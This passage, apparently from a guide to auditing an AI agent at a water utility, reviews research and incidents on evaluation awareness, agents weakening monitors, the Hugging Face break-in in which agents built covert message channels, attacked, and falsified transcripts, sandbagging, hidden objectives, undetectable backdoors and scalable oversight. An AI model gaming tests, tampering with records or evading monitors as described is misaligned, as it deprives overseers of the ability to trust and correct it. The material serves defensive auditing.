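### When the system affects the judge

Supervisors and auditors read what the agent writes, and convincing writing can influence them even if nobody intended it to. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, for example, agents made false diagnoses more believable. To limit this influence, the auditor can look at a schedule's predicted water levels and record a decision before reading the agent's reasons.

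An agent can also affect a program that scores it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised which public test it was taking and obtained the answers. The scores for those questions no longer measured the model's skill at finding obscure information on the web, which the test was designed to assess. The testing organisation METR (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to tamper with their own transcripts.

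An agent that works on an operator's software may also be able to access the operator's monitoring systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine coding tasks and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The auditor should therefore test the answer key, the scoring program and the monitor the same way as the log. The agent's account should be unable to change any of them or to read the answer key. The auditor should also ask who maintains these programs. If the utility uses a coding agent to update its monitor, an independent engineer should review every change, even those that look like routine tidying.

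The auditor can test an AI judge the same way as a monitor, by planting faults in some of the schedules it scores. Some of the faulty schedules should come with confident, well-written explanations, so the auditor can see whether the explanations change the scores.

### Realistic tests

After the results for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it urgently needed to make its test scenarios more realistic. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show one way to do this. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one from the same point, while another model imitated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

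To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed a third model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, slightly below the roughly 50% expected for a perfect simulation. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. When OpenAI left out every task in which either Astra or Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that the awareness shown in the models' reasoning explains the improvement, but the models could also have been aware of a test without showing it.

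The utility could build similar tests from its own records. It could replay a week from last August, with the original sensor readings, the crews' misspelled tickets and a few minor faults, and add one situation the auditor wants to test. The auditor should look for anything that could reveal to the system that it is being tested, such as an account named "test" or a clock showing the wrong year.

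Realistic emergencies are harder to produce. A week in which two mains burst, a sensor fails and an engineer asks for something forbidden would look suspicious even with perfect data. The auditor can spread these events over many simulated weeks, but then each run takes longer. Kumari reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. Its models may therefore recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, so a low measured rate does not prove that a test was realistic enough.

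The auditor can also run each scenario twice, once with a line saying it is a test and once without, as peralice did. If the results differ greatly, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If they don't differ, the agent may behave consistently or may have recognised the test both times.

### Samples from live use

Volkswagen's cars failed emissions tests on the road because their software recognised only the official test. The auditor can get a similar advantage by waiting until the agent has acted before choosing which actions to examine. The agent may know that the gateway logs everything, but it can't know which actions the auditor will pick. The auditor should choose the dates at random and not tell the utility in advance, or staff might supervise the agent more closely on those days.

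To compare the two settings, the auditor needs something to count in both. Suppose the gateway refused 3 of 3,000 schedules during tests and 24 of 3,000 in the plant. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not prove that the agent recognised the tests. A hot summer or a new housing estate might have made the live work harder. The auditor could replay the 24 refused situations on the rig. If the agent then submits acceptable schedules, the difference in setting becomes a more likely explanation, although randomness in the agent's answers could also contribute.

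A small sample can easily miss rare problems. At the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, about one in 1,600 tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks would contain none about 83% of the time. The auditor can instead screen every record with a program, then read the flagged ones and a random selection of the rest. Live use also contains few emergencies, and nobody should create a real one to see how the agent responds, so the auditor needs simulations as well as records of live use.

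### Comparing reports with records

The auditor checks a sample of the agent's reports against records that the agent can't change. Suppose the agent closes 200 maintenance tickets a week, noting on each that it checked the pump's vibration sensor. The auditor picks 60 and finds that in three cases the data historian shows no request for that sensor's data. At that rate, about ten tickets a week may contain a false claim. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. The utility can make the ticketing service reject any such note that lacks a matching request.

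As with the log, the auditor should also start from the controllers' records and check that the agent reported the events in them, because a report can mislead by leaving out something such as a failed start. This method takes little work and needs no access to the model, but it works only where an independent record exists. It can show that the agent never read a sensor, but not whether a reading the agent did take influenced its decision.

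### Measurements inside the model

Internal measurements can detect awareness that a model does not voice. A developer can also suppress the relevant patterns and run the same test again, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the model behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model, however, so worse behaviour could partly be a side effect. (The next section explains these methods and their limits.)

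The utility's auditor usually has no access to the model's weights but can ask the developer how often the model recognised similar tests as tests, whether it behaved better or worse when it did, and which version the developer measured. If the developer has no answer, the auditor should calculate the value of a pass for several recognition rates, as in the table above, and report the whole range.

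## Looking inside a model that nobody can fully read

The utility's gateway is an ordinary program, so an engineer can point to the line of code that rejects a speed above a pump's limit. The agent's model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted automatically. A single weight may contribute a little to thousands of unrelated answers. A model with 70 billion weights, printed at 5,000 to a page, would fill 14 million pages, and someone who read them all still couldn't tell what the agent would do when a reservoir runs low.

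An auditor would like to search the model's weights for problems that tests can miss. The agent might have a hidden aim, such as favouring pumps from one manufacturer. Someone might have planted a trigger that makes the agent stop the pumps when a maintenance ticket contains a certain phrase. Or the model might be able to reprogram a controller even though it failed every test of that skill.

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same between requests. Reading activations requires white-box access, which the developer has but the utility usually lacks.

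### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one that detects false reports by the agent, the developer's engineers would collect reports they know to be true or false, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation).

A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two true reports produce the activations (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two false ones produce (4, 1) and (5, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives −2 for each true report and 3 for each false one, so the engineers could set the threshold halfway between, at 0.5. A new report with the activation (4.5, 2) scores 2.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags it.

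A probe takes so little computing that it can check every action. But it needs labelled examples of true and false reports, and it learns any difference that separates the two groups. If most of the false reports came from night shifts, the probe may have learned to detect night shifts. The engineers therefore have to test it on reports from other plants and periods, including true reports that look suspicious.

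According to a 2024 finding listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, simple probes can detect when a model with a planted trigger is about to misbehave. Probes did less well against people trying to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt. A second team had to identify those two. Its probes correctly flagged one of them, but also raised false alarms on harmless models that the first team had trained to have odd habits, such as using double negatives. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly.

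When the rules then allowed the second team to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. But training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. It also improved some harmless models, so this method is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding ability.

### Feature dictionaries

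A probe detects only what its builders look for. A feature dictionary covers many more possibilities. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, which finds recurring patterns in a large collection of unlabeled activations and describes each activation as a sum of a few of those patterns. Researchers name each pattern after the texts in which it is most active.

Suppose a dictionary contains "pump 7" as (1, 0), "low demand" as (0, 1) and "crew on site" as (1, 2). The activation (2, 4) equals two times "crew on site". It also equals two times "pump 7" plus four times "low demand", but the method selects the description with fewer patterns. The auditor would learn that the model had represented the crew as on site before it started the pump. If the dictionary had no entry for the crew, the auditor would get the pump-and-demand description and miss the danger.

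The names researchers give to patterns inside a model can be wrong, because a pattern may respond to several unrelated subjects. To check a name, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name.

### Descriptions in plain language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns an activation into sentences. One model writes a description of the activation, and a second is trained to recreate the activation from that description alone. This training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about the original. The recreated activations eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones.

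Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

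The descriptions can also reveal information that a model's answers do not show. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays.

A description of what a model believes is harder to check because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made their test prompts more realistic, and found that the descriptions then mentioned a test less often or equally often. The descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output contained no mention of it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a rate below 1% in real conversations.

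The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the training does little to prevent this. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one or more false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A high score therefore shows that the description belongs to the right activation, but an individual sentence may still be false.

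Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. When they rewarded accurate claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Describing every token in a long transcript takes a lot of compute and may be unnecessary. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for signs of prompt injection and concealment. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens worked almost as well as describing all of them.

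### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the developer makes this text available, an auditor can read it without access to the model's activations. But the text may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models do not always describe their reasoning accurately.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the input. Suppose the agent writes that it chose pump 7 because that pump uses the least electricity. The auditor swaps the electricity figures for pumps 7 and 12 and repeats the request 30 times. If the agent still chooses pump 7 almost every time, electricity use did not determine the choice. The auditor might then reverse the order of the list of pumps and find that the agent tends to choose whichever suitable pump comes first.

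*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of experiment. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30, which showed that the original names had misled the model. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 and needs no access to the model's internals, so the utility's auditor could afford hundreds. The researchers also applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

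Auditors can still learn something from a model's written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on models with planted biases, such as a gender bias in clinical decisions. An automated auditor that could only question the models found a bias more often when the model's reasoning openly used it (a correlation of 0.79). However, a model may have a bias that its reasoning never mentions.

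### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Its hidden aim was to get high scores from the reward model, even where this made its answers worse.

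Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, where an auditor can find the invented study. The utility's auditor would almost never have that access.

Questioning the model helps very little. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from an openly available Llama model. Before they trained this version to conceal its odd habits, it explained them and even cited the study. Afterwards it almost never disclosed them, even when the automated questioner already had that information.

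In the rebuilt model, one dictionary pattern was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending films or adding needless decimal places. But the pattern was also active on chemistry terms and other technical subjects, so an auditor who did not already know the answer might have dismissed it.

### Automated auditors

A human team can attempt such a task only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that attempted it many times, with tools for chat, interpretability and searching the training data. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

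In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a different agent a similar task, this time without the training data. It succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without the plain-language descriptions and in 12% to 15% with them, according to Anthropic's figures as quoted by Machine Herald (2026). Feature dictionaries did not reliably help. They had an entry for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate to reward models.

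More access sometimes made agents less successful. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the early part, which contained the invented study. The agents with full access assumed that the fault arose late in training and searched the later data first.

AuditBench is a broader test that uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model resists disclosing. The automated auditor makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right. The table shows how some of the auditor's tools affected the result.

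| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a version of the model that researchers had steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and transcripts from another testing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads. On the models easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points.

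Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small addition to the weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. An automated auditor using this addition succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but the 58.0% in the table nearly matches their own result. On the rebuilt model with the hidden objective, the addition revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective itself.

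People can still contribute a great deal to such audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless models. A researcher who read an automated auditor's transcripts sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but left this out when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts.

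### Planted faults and natural ones

These success rates all come from models with faults researchers planted, and such faults may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. The models showed each quirk about equally often, but some models were much easier to interpret than others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, which is more realistic.

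Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked an AI model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Feature dictionaries, plain-language descriptions and a tool that answers questions about activations all failed to improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change made a difference.

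This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain a particular decision. It is weaker evidence against using them to generate ideas, because the experiment supplied the possible cause in advance. In the case of the Russian answers, the researchers did not yet have a good hypothesis, and they got one from the descriptions.

### Rice's theorem

Better tools will not make it possible to analyse every program automatically. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

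Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden command to a pump. An engineer could take any harmless calculation, add the forbidden command at the end, and run the checker on the result. The program sends the command only if the calculation finishes, so the checker would also tell us whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

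Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the utility's gateway. It is also not the main obstacle with a language model. The model takes a fixed number of steps to calculate each word and accepts inputs of limited length, so in principle someone could try every input. But a prompt with 1,000 positions, each holding any of 100,000 words or parts of words, has 10^5,000 possible versions, which is too many to test. An agent that works in an endless loop and can store unlimited notes comes closer to the programs the theorem covers.

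### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A result from cryptography is more directly relevant to audits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to alter any input slightly and get the output it wants. In the paper's example, a bank's loan model approves anyone who changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

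The theorem shows that if secure digital signatures exist and the auditor has only black-box access, the company can add a trigger to any classifier so that no efficient test will find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original. If the auditor can also see the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only certain training methods that produce simple networks. No efficient test can distinguish such a network with a trigger from one without, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

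The theorem does not show that any model in use has such a trigger, or that all planted triggers are impossible to find. Its white-box part does not cover language models trained in the usual way. The theorem also concerns only finding a trigger before it is used, so the gateway can still refuse the command if someone uses one to make the agent empty a reservoir.

### Checking where a model came from and proving what it can do

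One response is to check where the model came from. Comparing hashes of the weights file can show whether the model in use is the one the developer audited. Signed records of the training data and of everyone who changed the weights narrow down who could have planted a trigger. These checks can reveal a substituted model or later tampering, but they offer little protection if the developer is dishonest.

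The client can also take more control of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that it ran an agreed training program with random numbers the client supplied. Producing this proof takes much more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the client knows which training program it wants, and a utility that rents a finished model did not choose the program.

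They also suggest adding noise to the model's inputs. At the utility, rounding water levels to the nearest ten centimetres would similarly remove a trigger hidden in the millimetres. But an attacker who expected the rounding could use a larger change as the trigger.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that triggers are easier to recover if the attacker can only add bad examples to the training data. If a model can learn the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it through the same training. A trigger that is too hard to learn cannot get into the model this way. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the trigger, which an auditor is unlikely to have before someone has used it. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness of the training, so an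 audit of a developer should look closely at who can do either.

For small networks, engineers can prove limits that hold even if there is a trigger. Suppose a network sets a pump's speed, as a percentage of its rated speed, from two readings u and v that always lie between 0 and 1:

a = max(0, 2u − v), b = max(0, v − u), speed = 30 + 20a + 10b

Since a cannot exceed 2 and b cannot exceed 1, the speed cannot exceed 30 + 40 + 10 = 80%. This holds for every possible reading, including one chosen to activate a trigger. The true maximum is 70%, because a and b cannot reach their highest values together. In larger networks, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, and the resulting limit is usually too loose to be useful. A limit on speed also cannot rule out a trigger that runs the pump at 60% when it should be off.

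### What this evidence can add to an audit

Interpretability evidence is most useful when it gives the auditor something to test. Bazzani and Mossing recount that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The plain-language descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor could follow up by setting up similar situations and checking whether the agent also deletes evidence when it has nothing to hide.

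A developer can also look for changes after an update. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives each word before and after training. In a model with the 52 planted biases, the words that stood out included "chocolate", which pointed to one of the biases, and "AI", which pointed to their common theme. If the name of a pump manufacturer stood out after an update, the utility's auditor would have a reason to test for favouritism.

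A report that nothing was found is much weaker evidence than a flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an investigation flags 42% of those and 15% of the rest. It flags 42 models with a hidden aim and 135 without, so only 24% of the flagged models have one, and a flag is a reason for further tests. Of the 823 models it does not flag, 58 have a hidden aim, so a clean result lowers the auditor's estimate of that chance only slightly, from 10% to 7.0%.

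The auditor should ask the developer how often its methods find planted faults, how often they flag models without faults, and how many different training methods it used to plant the faults. If the developer reports only that its researchers found nothing, the auditor should give that almost no weight.

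## Reviewing work that is too large or too difficult for people

An auditor who cannot interpret a model's internals can still examine the work it produces, but there may be too much of it, or it may be too difficult for the reviewer. The utility's log of 10,000 actions a day is too long to review in full, although a person could understand any single entry. A new scheduling program would be too difficult if the agent based it on mathematics that nobody at the utility knows. Hiring more reviewers or reading a random sample helps with the log, but more reviewers help little with the program if none of them can follow it.

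AI agents can produce a huge amount of text in a few days. A transcript, the record of one agent's actions and reasoning, can run to five million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 3.75 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 250 hours to read it. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take 325,000 hours, or about 160 working years. In the summer of 2026, three investigators had six days for a task of roughly this size.

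### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices on three short visits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models.

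METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the work. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The work had no pass marks, so it was not an audit in the strict sense.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after that period. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the alerts that its staff had failed to act on were outside the scope. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The report is therefore much more informative about one week in July than about the chance of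 a repeat.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted in the report every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible, and they hoped to learn enough about the scoring program to cheat it. The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three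 to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

### Testing whether the records were complete

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what the model had done, but could not change an instruction and see whether the model would act the same way again. METR also had to request each set of data because it could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

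By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they later drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

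OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the last. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages and a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100, the transcripts could still be missing the agents behind almost 5% of messages, so this sample alone does not quite support "well over."

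The test was useful because the messages and the transcripts came from separate records, like the pump controllers' memory and the gateway's log at the utility. But OpenAI supplied both, and the test could not reveal agents that communicated only by other routes. METR looked for such routes in the transcripts and found a few, which seemed to carry a small share of the communication.

### AI analysts that needed checking themselves

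The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each in about 16 minutes. They searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents.

The AI analysts then wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could not check in full either. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while.

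Other errors were harder to see because a summary could mislead even when each sentence in it was accurate. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's account did not make the deception clear. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was.

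METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that their AI analysts lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in six days.

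Some of the findings are better supported than others. The investigators checked the completeness of the records in several ways, and OpenAI repeated the first version of that test. The support is weaker for the report's finding that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack partly to learn about the scoring program, because an AI analyst assigned those motives and nobody had time to inspect its work closely. An auditor who relies on AI analysts should state beside each finding whether and how a person checked it.

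### Dividing the work among AI auditors

The utility's auditor could give each of 24 copies of a model one hour of the agent's log, or about 417 actions. But some dangers are visible only across several hours of the log. In the earlier example, the agent closed a ticket that showed a crew at pump 7 and started the pump an hour later. One copy would see a duplicate ticket being closed, another would see an ordinary pump start, and neither would report a problem.

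The auditor can reduce this risk by dividing the same log in more than one way. Each copy in a second group could read a week of records about one pump, including the tickets. Another model can combine the results, but it may drop the most important ones, as the automated auditor did when it left clear evidence of sabotage out of its summaries. Every statement in a summary should therefore cite the log entries that support it, so that a person can check a sample.

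Spot checks have to include the material in which the AI auditor found nothing, because checking only its alarms shows how often it is wrong to worry, not how much it misses. Comparing two AI auditors gives another estimate. Suppose one finds 40 faults in a month's log and the other finds 30, and 20 of these are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If it finds half of all faults, its 30 suggest a total of

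30 / 0.5 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different faults between them, so about ten seem to be missing.

Like the earlier figures for two monitors, this estimate assumes that the auditors miss different things. Suppose the log also contains 40 faults that neither model can detect. They are on neither list, so the estimate stays at 60 although the true total is 100. Even models from different developers may share such blind spots if they were trained on similar texts. The audited agent may have them too. If it wrongly puts a valve's closing time at two minutes, an auditor built on the same model may accept the figure without looking it up.

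The auditor should combine models from different developers with ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, and deliberately insert faults to see which ones each model or program finds. The people inserting the faults should include plant engineers, who know about mistakes that may not appear in a language model's training data.

### When the auditor becomes a target

An AI auditor also gives attackers a new way in. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks the machines used by nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where Maiti is an executive. In March 2026 the agent reported four serious faults. One machine had 12 keys in a start-up file, two let other users read the file that held an agent's credentials, and another exposed a key to a cloud service. Automated procedures corrected all four the same day. The results are useful, though an ordinary program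 that checks file permissions and searches for keys could probably have found the same faults.

To do this work, the auditing agent could log in to all nine machines and change some audit log settings. Anyone who took it over would gain the same access, so Maiti considers it the most valuable target. The company limited the agent's account and recorded its actions in logs that it could not alter. Maiti also suggests separating the program that looks for faults from the one that repairs them, with separate permission for each.

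At the utility, an AI auditor needs permission only to read the logs and write one report. If it also made repairs, it would end up reviewing its own work. It reads a great deal of text that outsiders may have written, and the human auditor can test whether such text misleads it by adding a maintenance ticket with the false claim that someone has already reviewed the week's entries and found no faults. If the AI auditor then stops looking, an attacker could stop it the same way.

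### Letting models argue

More copies of a model can read more, but they may still be unable to judge work by a more capable model. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for attempts to supervise a stronger system with a weaker overseer. In one method, debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides between them.

Suppose two models are asked whether tonight's schedule leaves enough water for the fire service. One answers yes. The other answers no, on the grounds that the forecast leaves out a factory that fills its tanks at 3 a.m. The supervisor may not be able to repeat the whole calculation, but can check whether the forecast includes the factory.

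Without the second model, the supervisor would hear only one side, an arrangement that researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three earlier sets of experiments that compared consultancy with debate. When the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy. Human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An operator who reads only the agent's case for a schedule is in much the same position.

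Newer results show that debate does not always help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that one setting raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that debate helped.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation, based on code and logic tasks that a program could mark. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect for two pairs of models in which the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so long exchanges used more computation for little further gain.

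Models can also cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advising models, so an auditor should not assume that the same method suits every supervisor.

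The utility could test these methods on 100 old schedules whose results it already knows. If the critic cannot pick out the bad ones better than the supervisor can, its arguments are unlikely to help. The utility should also record how often supervisors look up a disputed fact, since a supervisor who just picks the more convincing speaker could do worse than one who heard no argument.

### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

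In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. They rated each model's general ability with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11.

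They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. If one step across the whole gap works 40% of the time and each of four smaller steps works 90% of the time, the chain succeeds in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

of cases, so it is worth using. If each small step worked only 75% of the time, the chain would succeed in 32% of cases and the single step would be better. The table gives the calculated success rates for a total gap of 400 points.

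| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in an invented story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for larger gaps. These numbers can't be applied directly to a waterworks, because the models are now old and the games are much simpler than real work. Many of the hidden faults were obvious to people, and a model that escapes in a story might not manage it in practice. The debates also depended on the two sides really opposing each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. On the other hand, a real overseer may have help that the games left out, such as permission limits and independent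 logs.

Even so, the best of these methods failed almost half the time, far too often for it to be the only protection on a water main. An auditor can learn more from the differences between the games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the coding game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote hidden faults that worked. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from any increase in ability.

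### Checking a proof without understanding it

Reviewers can check some work without matching the author's skill. Suppose an AI gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633. Finding these factors takes some searching, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, regardless of how the AI found them or whether it is honest.

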